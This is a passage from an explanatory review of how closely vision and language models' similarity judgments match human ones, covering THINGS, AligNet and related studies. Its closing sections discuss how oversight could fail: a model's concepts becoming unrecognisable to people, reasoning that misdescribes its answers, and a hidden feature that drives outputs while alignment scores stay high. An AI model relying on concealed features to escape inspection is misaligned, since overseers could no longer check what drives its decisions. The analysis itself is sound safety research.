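where the probabilities come from the usual softmax formula, applied to the transformed lists. The first part falls as the network gets better at predicting people's answers. The second part is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the example, the W that fixes the starfish costs 0.5² + 2² = 4.25 times λ, whereas leaving the lists alone costs 2 times λ, so the program will only make the change if it improves the predictions enough. Without a penalty, a grid with a million weights could fit accidents in the training answers that don't recur in new ones.

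Muttenthaler and colleagues also avoided the weakness in Peterson's first test. They split the objects into two groups, fitted W on triplets from one group, tested it on triplets from the other, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two. This removed about two thirds of the answers and left roughly 433,000 for training and 54,000 for testing in each round.

Fitting raised the scores a lot, but some much more than others. Before fitting, AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, scored 50.5%, ahead of the largest CLIP transformer at 46.7%. AlexNet's score here is the better of two layers, which may give it an advantage. After fitting, AlexNet reached 53.8% and CLIP 60.6%. CLIP evidently contains much more of the information behind people's choices, but a zero-shot test doesn't show this because of how the information is arranged. The finding that training on images and text brings networks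 closer to people rests largely on fitted scores like these, since the zero-shot scores were inconsistent.

A transformation learned from THINGS also improved the match with the two other datasets, which had different pictures and participants. This is good evidence that the transformation captures something general about human similarity. The result is also better than the one Peterson and colleagues got from weights fitted to a single category.

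### What fitting could not recover

The best networks all scored between 60% and 61.5%, below both the 67.2% ceiling and the 64% that an embedding built directly from the human answers can reach. The image-and-text networks had trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but their scores after fitting differed little. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more data would close the gap, and suggest that networks may need some other kind of supervision during training. They tried only linear transformations, though, and concede that a simple non-linear one might do better.

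To see where the networks fell short, the researchers sorted the triplets by 45 human dimensions, which closely resemble those Hebart's group had found. For example, a triplet belonged to the food dimension if food was the main thing its two similar objects shared. Most networks did well on food and animals. Sports-related and royal objects were much harder, especially for networks trained only on ImageNet. CLIP and the JFT-3B network did far better on them.

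A likely reason is that a crown and a throne don't look much alike. People group them because they know what the objects are for, and captions often convey this. In general, the more a dimension mattered to people's choices, the easier it was to recover from a network. Even after fitting, though, CLIP and its relatives did worse than the older ImageNet networks on outdoor objects and on powdery ones.

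The finding about size may not hold for other tasks. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people learn a hidden rule by trial and error, for instance that one cartoon dinosaur likes gifts made of metal and another doesn't. They then trained a simple linear model on each of 86 networks' representations, gave it the same sequence of pictures, and checked how well it predicted people's choices. Larger vision networks predicted the choices better (a rank correlation of 0.48), and so did networks trained on more images (0.52).

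Demircan and colleagues suggest that learning a rule demands more of a representation than judging similarity does. But larger networks also tend to have more training data, and the correlation with size doesn't separate the effects of size and data. When the researchers compared training objectives, they did control for data, and networks trained to match pictures to captions still did better than those trained on pictures alone. Scores on their tasks correlated only moderately with odd-one-out scores (0.54 zero-shot and 0.61 fitted), even though the pictures and the hidden rules both came from THINGS.

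### Does the best-fitting network have the right representation?

A fitted score is often taken as a measure of how closely a network's representation resembles the human one. In October 2025 Avitan and Golan tested whether it can do this job, using artificial answers whose true source they knew. Their procedure was this:

1. Fit a transformation to each of twenty networks using the human THINGS answers, and set the temperature so that the network's simulated answers vary as much as people's do.
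2. Pick one network as the source, and draw one answer from its probabilities for each of a large number of new triplets.
3. Fit all twenty networks to these answers from scratch, including the source.
4. Test them on pictures that played no part in the fitting, and see whether the source scores highest.

They ran this 30 times for each source, or 600 runs for each number of training answers. Picking a winner at random would be right 5% of the time. With a few thousand training answers, the source won less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is more typical of an experiment than the millions in THINGS, it won less than half the time. Its success rate levelled off just below 80%, even with 4.2 million answers.

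This test is easier than a real study, where the source is the human mind and not one of the twenty candidate networks. Here the correct source was always among the candidates.

The scores on real human answers help to explain the failures. The averages and ranges below come from Avitan and Golan's results for the same twenty networks, with increasing freedom to adjust the representation:

| What fitting can change | Weights for a list of 1,000 numbers | Average score | Lowest to highest |
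|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% to 53.7% |
| One weight per number | 1,000 | 49.4% | 39.9% to 55.8% |
| 30 weighted sums of the numbers | 30,000 | 55.7% | 51.2% to 59.4% |
| The full grid | 1,000,000 | 55.5% | 50.7% to 59.6% |

Fitting raises the average by 12 points and roughly halves the gap between the best and worst networks. Each network is adjusted towards the same human answers, so the networks also become more alike. For example, a vision transformer trained to name categories beat a CLIP network by 6 points before fitting, but the two were nearly equal afterwards. When Avitan and Golan allowed less adjustment, the source won more often but all the networks predicted people less well. The table suggests that some of the freedom to adjust is unnecessary, since 30 weighted sums predict people as well as the full grid does.

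One CLIP network wrongly won many contests in which another network had produced the answers. Fitting had changed its arrangement of the pictures very little, because that arrangement was already fairly close to the human one. The networks that most often lost on their own answers, such as Inception-ResNet-V2, had changed a great deal during fitting.

This makes sense because Avitan and Golan's penalty pulls W towards leaving the representation as it was. A network that starts far from the human arrangement therefore has to relearn a large change from noisy answers, while one that starts nearby needs only a small change to give much the same answers. The failures persisted when every network had a list of 500 numbers, so a difference in the number of weights did not cause them.

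A high fitted score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents things as people do, and even weaker evidence that it does so better than a network that scores one point lower. Avitan and Golan describe the best fitted networks as close to the noise ceiling, but 59.6% is only about three quarters of the way from chance to that ceiling, so these networks still don't fully predict human choices.

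This problem doesn't affect the 2023 study's comparisons of architecture and objective in the first table, because they involve no fitting. It is more of a concern for the advantage of image-and-text training. In a larger set of 30 networks, Avitan and Golan checked whether the winner at least had the same type of objective as the source, and it did in 73.7% of runs. That is well short of reliable, but CLIP led AlexNet by about 7 points after fitting, much more than the gaps between the top networks. Demircan and colleagues' controlled comparison also supports the advantage, so it is probably real.

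Collecting more answers of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures on which the candidate networks disagree, and restricting the transformation, for example by banning negative values, as Zheng's group did for the THINGS embedding. They also suggest building networks that need less adjustment.

### The same question for language models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) put a similar question to 77 openly available language models. They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and used their names instead of photographs. Each model answered 35,000 questions asking which of two objects was more like a third. A program turned the answers into a map with 30 dimensions, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to match the human map as closely as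 possible. This method is much more restricted than a full linear transformation, because it can't stretch one dimension more than another.

The strongest predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models and models trained on more text also matched people better when each property was considered alone (correlations of 0.45 and 0.33), but neither property made a significant difference once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for the models' other properties. The width of a model's layers and the length of text it can handle at once did make a significant difference after this adjustment. A second test with 213 emotion words gave broadly similar results.

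Like the vision study, this one found that what a model is trained to do matters more than its total size. The two disagree about architecture, since width helped language models but no aspect of architecture seemed to help vision networks. However, widening the layers is one of the main ways to make a model larger, so the finding that width matters and size doesn't is less clear-cut.

The results also differ on training data. More varied data brought vision networks closer to human judgments, but the amount of text had no separate effect on language models. Studdiford and colleagues had too little documentation to examine what the text contained. Training with captions also helped vision networks, whereas training on images did not help language models and predicted a slightly worse match after adjusting for other factors. This last result is shaky because only a few of the 77 models had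 been trained on images.

The language study also measures something different, because its maps come from models' answers, whereas the vision scores come from the networks' internal representations. Du's group found that answers and internal representations can differ within a single model. A model without instruction tuning may arrange animals and tools internally as people do and still answer questions about their similarity poorly. Instruction tuning might improve the answers without changing the underlying arrangement much.

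Two other results fit this suspicion. FastText, an older and far smaller system that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, came notably close to the human map. GPT-5.4, which is far more capable than any of the 77 models, matched people less well than some of them.

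## AligNet: training vision models to match human judgments

AligNet retrains a whole vision network so that it arranges pictures more as people do, whereas a linear transformation rearranges only the network's output. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) present the method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025.

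The AligNet paper argues that vision models capture fine-grained similarities, such as those between dog breeds, but miss broader ones, such as what a dog and a fish have in common. For example, one standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

The way networks learn makes this likely. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network trained to name 1,000 categories only has to keep the categories apart. It could place tabby cats closer to raccoons than to other cats and still name everything correctly. Training on captions is similarly loose, because once a cluster of pictures is far enough from the rest, its exact position barely affects the training objective. Networks pick up some broad structure,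 partly because related things often look alike, but their training doesn't require it.

### How the method works

The obvious remedy is to retrain networks directly on the THINGS answers. But those 4.7 million answers concern only 1,854 pictures, and a large network can fit them without learning anything general. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this on two networks, nearly every version became worse than the original at learning ImageNet categories from a single example. AligNet instead uses the human answers to adjust one network, which then answers questions about far more pictures:

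1. Fit a teacher. The researchers froze SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained to match pictures to captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its output to the THINGS answers. Its odd-one-out score rose from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.67%.
2. Cluster ImageNet. The teacher converted about 1.28 million photographs into lists of numbers, and a standard program grouped photographs with similar lists.
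3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. Label the triplets. For each one, the teacher computed the three similarities and turned them into probabilities with the softmax formula.
5. Train other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. Training one network to copy another's output is called distillation.

People judged none of the ten million triplets, so the students learn from an imitation of human judgment. The imitation is fairly good, about 85% of the way from chance to the ceiling, but the students learn its mistakes too. The choice of triplets also matters. Students trained on random triplets did much worse at learning from single examples, while triplets chosen using ImageNet's own categories worked as well as those chosen using the clusters.

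For each triplet, let p be the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs and q the student's. Averaged over triplets, training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The first part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, as it might for a triplet that divides people. A student that gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 ranks the same pair highest, but its divergence is 0.76. A student that gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 ranks a different pair highest, and its divergence is only 0.02. This part of the loss therefore trains students to match the teacher's uncertainty as well as its choice of which picture to reject.

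To include this uncertainty, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what share of people would choose each answer for a THINGS triplet, then fitted the teacher to those estimates instead of to a single answer per triplet.

In the second part, θ stands for the student's parameters and θ* for their values before retraining. This penalty discourages large changes to these parameters, which helps preserve the fine detail the student has already learned.

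### The Levels judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, to test models separately on broad and fine similarities. The 473 participants judged triplets of photographs from ImageNet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scored a point when its choice matched the majority's.

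The table gives scores before and after retraining for five networks of the same size. ViT-B learned to name ImageNet categories, and CapPa learned to write captions. The two DINO networks learned from unlabelled photographs, and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with captions.

| | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
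| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| One person against the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

On coarse triplets, the range rose from 36.09–57.38% to 65.70–68.56%. All the retrained networks beat the human-to-human agreement of 61.92%, but this doesn't mean that they detected anything people missed. If four people reject the starfish and one rejects the cat, four of the five match the majority of the others, so human agreement is 80%. A model that rejects the starfish scores 100% just by giving the most common answer. The human figure measures how often a typical person matches the majority, and a model can beat it by making fewer idiosyncratic choices.

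The THINGS ceiling is harder to beat because those scores count matches with individual answers, including unusual ones. None of the retrained networks reached it, and the best scored 62.5%.

The Levels results support only part of the original diagnosis. Before retraining, most networks did well on class-boundary triplets, which resemble the task of naming categories, but all except DINOv1 were well below human agreement on fine triplets. So most networks separated the categories but didn't arrange the pictures within a category as people do. Retraining also helped on fine triplets, although THINGS contains no human judgments of this kind. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that the teacher's own fine structure combined well with the broad structure from people.

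The researchers also gave the Levels triplets to two of Google's general-purpose chatbots. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority on 55.0% of coarse triplets, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3%, about as often as a typical person. The paper concludes that both did substantially worse than the AligNet networks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 61.3% on fine triplets, better than three of the five networks in the table. It had no special training on similarity judgments, so the gap on coarse triplets may well have narrowed in later models.

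The retrained networks also tended to be more uncertain about triplets that people took longer to judge. Participants took a median of 2.04 seconds over class-boundary triplets and 3.25 seconds over coarse ones, and they were slower on triplets they disagreed about. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities it assigned to the three possible pairs, which is zero when one pair has all the probability and highest when the three are equal. On coarse triplets, the correlation between this entropy and response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining to between 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards. The training data contained estimates of human disagreement but no response times, so the networks were not directly trained to match them.

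### Performance on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the retrained networks were better at ordinary vision tasks. In one-shot learning, a simple classifier is trained on the network's representation of one labelled picture from each category, then sorts new pictures into those categories. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

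Another test, BREEDS, measures how well a network performs under distribution shift, when the pictures it is given differ from those it was trained on. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles. All the networks improved on BREEDS. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify.

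Most of the students' one-shot improvement came from copying a stronger network rather than from the human-like structure. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, which had never learned from the THINGS answers, most of the improvement remained. The human answers added a small but statistically significant gain.

The evidence that human judgments helped is stronger on BREEDS. Even the teacher improved after training on triplets that its own adjusted version had labelled, so it can't simply have been copying a more capable network. But BREEDS takes its broad categories from WordNet, a human-built hierarchy of concepts, so it favours models with the kind of structure that AligNet teaches. A network trained from scratch on the AligNet triplets alone did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS sets. The same network reached only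 about 27% in one-shot learning on ImageNet, compared with 56% for SigLIP, so the broad arrangement is evidently not enough when a task requires detail.

The benefits may also shrink as networks improve. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, gained less from the same training, and the effect was negligible or harmful on unusual versions of ImageNet.

Human similarity judgments may not be necessary for the broad structure either. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet images into 2 to 64 broad classes, which a program derived from an existing network's representations or from raw pixels. These networks matched the THINGS judgments better than any others in the comparison.

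### Does agreement with people help in general?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) looked for a general relationship between how closely a model agrees with humans and how well it learns from a few examples. They predicted that models with either high or low agreement would learn better than those in between, and compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human ratings.

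Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it more like a sheep than a cake?", and the student interprets each answer in its own representation. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer carries

$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

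bits of useful information. With no disagreement, this is 1 bit. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at ε = 0.3 it is 0.12, so it needs more than eight times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student that knows it is usually wrong can reverse every answer.

The results had roughly the predicted U shape. On ImageNet-A, the five models that agreed most with people averaged 59.9% accuracy, the five nearest the middle 10.3%, and the five that agreed least 30.9%. After Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between robustness and distance from average agreement were modest (0.11 to 0.24). They estimate that agreement with people predicts about 20% of the variation in how well models learn from a single example.

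The theory may not explain the low end of the U, though. A model whose similarities were unrelated to human ones would disagree with people about half the time, which the theory treats as the worst case. To benefit from low agreement, a model would have to disagree with people systematically, and there is little reason to expect this of a vision network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also report that one family of models, BEiT, combined very low agreement with good learning from few examples, so the U may partly reflect how researchers built particular models. A model doesn't need to agree with people to perform well. For problems such as protein folding and drug design, they say that a model should match the laws governing the system rather than human representations.

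The type of human judgment matters too. NIGHTS is a set of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. For each triplet, people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference picture. The pictures in a triplet usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. Six to ten people judged each triplet in the final set, and all of them chose the same variation. DreamSim, the similarity model that Chong and colleagues later adapted to individuals, learned from these judgments.

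In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained several networks on NIGHTS. Training moved the variation people preferred closer to the reference than the other variation, by at least a small margin. The retrained networks did better on 35 of 36 measures of counting objects, 27 of 36 measures of judging depth, and 16 of 20 measures of dividing a picture into its parts. When the task was to find a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot, the best network's first choice was correct 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%.

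However, the retrained networks became worse at classifying natural images. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that this happens in fine-grained tasks because pictures that look alike may belong to different categories. By contrast, training on an equal number of THINGS triplets made the networks worse at both counting and finding garments. This is unsurprising because a person comparing an aeroplane, an elephant and a football doesn't need to count.

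Human judgments therefore help when they depend on the same properties as the task, and can do harm when they don't. Agreement with people may also make a network easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that models whose coarse similarities matched human ones had features that people could interpret more easily, while agreement on fine similarities made no clear difference. The reported statistics imply that these correlations were based on only about six models, so the result is suggestive at best.

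### Distinctions that training can remove

The 2023 forerunner of AligNet shows most clearly what a network can lose. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS answers in two ways. The first used the penalty on large weights from the earlier comparison of networks. Suppose one number in the representation separates two breeds of cat, and no THINGS answer depends on it. The penalty pushes the weight on that number towards zero, because keeping the weight adds to the penalty without improving the fit, and the two breeds merge in the transformed representation.

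The second method, called gLocal, penalises changes to the representation instead, so leaving a useful number alone costs nothing. It also includes a term that keeps each picture's close neighbours close. The results for a large CLIP network were as follows:

| | Original | Penalty on large weights | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out score on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Pictures that kept their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
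| Accuracy after five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The two methods matched people equally well, but the first lost 20 points of accuracy and the second gained 2, so the THINGS score alone couldn't have shown which representation had lost its fine structure. For the same reason, a high score doesn't prove that a network has stopped using distinctions people don't make. For example, the gLocal network kept most of its original neighbours, including any that people would find strange.

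This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to use such training to make a capable model's groupings recognisable. Matching human judgments would move the model's representation of a poisonous mushroom closer to that of its harmless lookalike. If the two representations became identical, no later part of the system could tell the mushrooms apart. Training that preserves the difference keeps the model more useful, but the model may still rely on something that people can't see.

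AligNet's penalty on changed parameters should prevent the worst losses, and none of the networks in the Levels table became worse on fine triplets. But AligNet does change which differences between pictures affect how close together a network places them. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for pairs of pictures from one category on which students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers disagreed most. For example, the AligNet student placed two pictures of golf carts close together, while the other student kept them apart, apparently because they differed in colour or style.

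The researchers then asked 49 people to rate 200 such pairs, and every one of them gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. But the researchers had told them to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, which favoured AligNet. Someone trying to detect altered photographs might need the differences that the raters ignored.

The AligNet tests all use categories or judgments that people supplied, so they would also miss the losses that matter most here, which are losses of distinctions that nobody makes. Sundaram and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS largely preserved performance on specialised images, including medical ones, but people defined those categories too. To detect the losses, researchers would need an independent measurement, such as a chemical test of the mushrooms. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments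 contain flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with them may not always be desirable.

An alternative is to leave the network alone and change how a system compares its representations. The context-sensitive model that Born and colleagues built does this, and they tested it with both ordinary and AligNet-trained networks:

| | No adjustment | Fixed transformation | Context-sensitive |
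|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context improved every network, including those that AligNet had already retrained. With context, SigLIP did almost as well without AligNet retraining as with it. The ImageNet-trained ViT still needed AligNet, which suggests that its original representation lacked some of the necessary information or held it in a form that was hard to recover. Some of the gain from context comes from the way Born and colleagues constructed their triplets, as noted earlier. But using context also keeps a feature that is ignored for one question available for the next.

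## The argument that models past human level will form groupings people cannot recognise

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, includes a prediction about how neural networks will change as they become more capable. Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of these networks. Hubinger discussed the post with him at length, but warns that it is an interpretation of Olah's views.

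On this account, very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, gives each input a weight. Somewhat larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. In still larger models, the concepts become clearer. Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Olah expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which they would move towards concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

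The comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet supports only the claim that concepts get clearer. The post offers no evidence for the alien stage, which Olah put forward as a hypothesis. Mahner and colleagues' later comparison of vision models doesn't clearly support either claim. People found the dimensions that many models share much easier to interpret, but more accurate models didn't have more or fewer of them.

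"Alien" also has more than one meaning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the word only for concepts that a model has, that people lack, and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. This excludes concepts that people could learn with some effort. Olah's phrase could refer to either kind, and the two have very different consequences.

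### The argument in four steps

The post doesn't spell out why concepts should become alien, but the reasoning is probably something like this:

1. Training rewards a model for any distinction between inputs that improves its answers.
2. The distinctions people make are only some of the useful ones.
3. Once a model makes all the useful distinctions that people make, it can only improve by making others.
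4. People who oversee a model by inspecting its groupings need to recognise them, so this kind of oversight will fail as models improve.

Training rewards useful distinctions, but it can also reward a model for detecting the grass in photos of sheep instead of the sheep, and it leaves much of a representation's arrangement undetermined. A model that performs well below human level can therefore form groupings that puzzle people, so a strange grouping is not in itself a sign of superhuman ability.

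People almost certainly miss some useful distinctions, such as the one between a poisonous mushroom and its harmless lookalike. But they can learn new ones, as an experienced birdwatcher sees differences that a beginner doesn't. Models also lack some distinctions that people make. The ImageNet networks, for instance, did badly on royal and sports-related objects. A model could therefore overtake people on some task and still have human distinctions left to learn.

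The third step is the weakest, because a model can improve without making any new distinctions. Suppose that one look at a photograph gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, using only cues that people use. Now take three looks whose errors are independent, and go with the majority. The majority is right if all three looks are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

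Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6% with no new cue, and with eleven looks it would be 98.8%. These figures hold only if the looks' errors are independent. If all the looks fail on the same photographs, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and real systems will fall somewhere in between. A model can also beat people by remembering more examples, weighting familiar cues better, not getting tired, or, in a game, looking further ahead.

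Taking a majority vote over several looks doesn't help when the familiar cues carry no information. If each of three looks is right 50% of the time, the majority is also right 50% of the time. So if a model does well on a question that people can only guess at, even when those people have training and plenty of time, the model is probably using something they don't. This would be much better evidence for the argument than a model beating people by a few points on a task they are already good at.

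Part of the third step might still hold in another form, because a model can combine familiar properties into an unfamiliar grouping. For example, a model could score photographs on forty ordinary properties, give each property its own weight, and group the photographs whose total passes some threshold. A person could see all forty properties and calculate the total on paper, but still be unable to recognise the grouping by looking.

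One of Olah's hopes was that developers would examine what a model had learned before releasing it, and start again if they found something dangerous. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the mismatch between human and machine concepts as an obstacle to this kind of oversight, because nothing guarantees that the features a model relies on will translate well into human ones. The mismatch could also make a model's written reasoning misleading. When a model has to put an unfamiliar concept into words, the nearest human concept may be only a rough fit, so the explanation would misdescribe what produced the answer.

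*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also treats the limits of human understanding as part of the safety problem. It asks whether models have stable representations that don't fit human categories and that affect what the models do. The effect on behaviour matters because an alien grouping that never influences a model's output is harmless. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a similar point in describing the conjecture that underlies the study of networks' inner workings. The conjecture is that models may have some alien concepts, but that few or none of these are vital to their behaviour.

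### Recognisable and checkable groupings

The argument conflates two properties of a grouping. A grouping is recognisable if a person can pick out new members by looking, if necessary after training. It is checkable if some independent measurement can confirm who the members are, even if nobody can see the grouping. The lookalike mushrooms are checkable because a chemical test can identify them, though people cannot do so by looking. People can pick out rooms that look cosy, but no independent measurement could show that they had chosen wrongly.

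*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing directly whether someone has grasped a machine concept. The model teaches the concept through examples and quizzes, and the person then predicts whether it applies to new cases, such as unfamiliar chess positions. If half of twenty new positions fit the concept, someone guessing will get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. Peterson's participants did something similar when they learned to sort photographs into a network's clusters.

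Sometimes nobody can look up whether the concept applies to a case. Researchers can then test whether the person gets better at the task, for example whether their chess rating rises. This is weaker evidence, because a rating can also rise through ordinary practice.

People can always run the model to see which inputs it groups together, but this only confirms how the model behaves. A chemical test of the mushrooms is independent of the model and can show how often the model is right, but not what it relies on. A network might separate the mushrooms almost perfectly in one forest because the poisonous ones grow in darker soil, and people would only discover the error when they used the network in another forest.

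Some groupings would be impossible for people to recognise and impractical to check. Suppose a model sorts job applicants by how well they will be doing in ten years, and nobody can see what the favoured applicants have in common. People could in principle check the model's predictions, but only after ten years, and only for the applicants who got the job. Oversight would be very difficult in cases like this. In the mushroom case, people can use measurement to check much of what they can't check by inspection.

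### What a high alignment score cannot rule out

If a very capable model turned out to match human similarity judgments closely, this might look like a refutation of the whole argument. It wouldn't be, and a small example shows why. Take four mushrooms: a pale harmless one, a pale poisonous one, a red harmless one and a red poisonous one. A model represents each with two numbers. The first is colour, which is 0 for pale and 10 for red. The second is a faint trace of the poison that people can't see, which is 0 or 1. The four lists are therefore (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). People judge by colour alone, which gives these distances:

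| Pair of mushrooms | Distance for people | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both pale | 0 | 1 |
| Both red | 0 | 1 |
| Different colours, both harmless | 10 | 10 |
| Different colours, both poisonous | 10 | 10 |
| Different colours, only the red one poisonous | 10 | 10.05 |
| Different colours, only the pale one poisonous | 10 | 10.05 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99999. The model also makes the same odd-one-out choice as people in all four triplets, because it always picks the mushroom whose colour differs from the other two. The second number accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the representation, but if the model labels a mushroom poisonous when that number is above 0.5, the number alone determines the label, regardless of colour. So a direction with little variance can determine the output while barely affecting the score.

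The choice of test items can hide the feature. If the researchers had shown only harmless mushrooms, the second number would always have been 0, and no score could have detected the feature. The THINGS judgments use only one picture of each object, so they would not reveal any feature that varies only between pictures of the same object. A researcher who suspected a particular feature could choose pictures that vary it, but the argument is about features that nobody has thought of.

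Real scores do depend heavily on a few directions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared image models with language models given descriptions of the same pictures. Three directions made up 80% of the weight in centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that depends mostly on the directions in which items vary most. Models of the same type largely agreed on the remaining directions, so these were not noise. The study doesn't show that these minor directions determine what a model does, so the mushroom example is still only a possibility, though high scores don't rule it out.

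A low score wouldn't prove the argument right either, since the model may only be weighting familiar features differently.

### Natural abstractions

The main opposing view is that the world itself limits which groupings are worth having. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides this view into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
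- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many different kinds of mind or machine learn roughly the same summaries.

A box of gas is the standard illustration. A full description would give the position and velocity of every molecule, but someone who wants to know how the gas will affect the rest of a machine needs little more than its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. If X is the full description, f(X) the summary and Y something far away, the claim is that

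$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Once you know the summary, the remaining details don't improve your predictions. Wentworth argues that this is why science works. The speed of a sled could depend on billions of things, but a few variables are enough to predict it.

If all three claims are true, a superhuman model can discover few useful groupings that people don't already have, and its advantage must come mostly from using the familiar ones better. Human-compatibility seems the most doubtful of the three. People managed without the number zero for a long time, and quantum mechanics needed concepts that nobody had in 1850. A defender can answer that people learn such concepts once they need them, just as someone from the tropics quickly picks up the idea of snow. This is a good answer to the claim that machine concepts will be untranslatable, but it is less reassuring about the period before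 anyone has translated them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also concerns concepts, and people can have a concept without being able to apply it by looking. "Poisonous" is an excellent natural abstraction, because knowing that a mushroom is poisonous lets you predict a great deal about what will happen to whoever eats it. People have had the concept for thousands of years, but they still can't see which of two identical-looking mushrooms is poisonous. So even if the hypothesis is entirely true, a model could have groupings that people fail to recognise, though people could probably check them.

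### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a related claim, supported by more data, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks trained in different ways, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposedly learning to represent the reality that casts them.

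Their measure compares neighbours. For each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, a vision model finds the 10 most similar pictures, and a language model finds the 10 captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models, k is the number of neighbours (10) and n is the number of items. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01.

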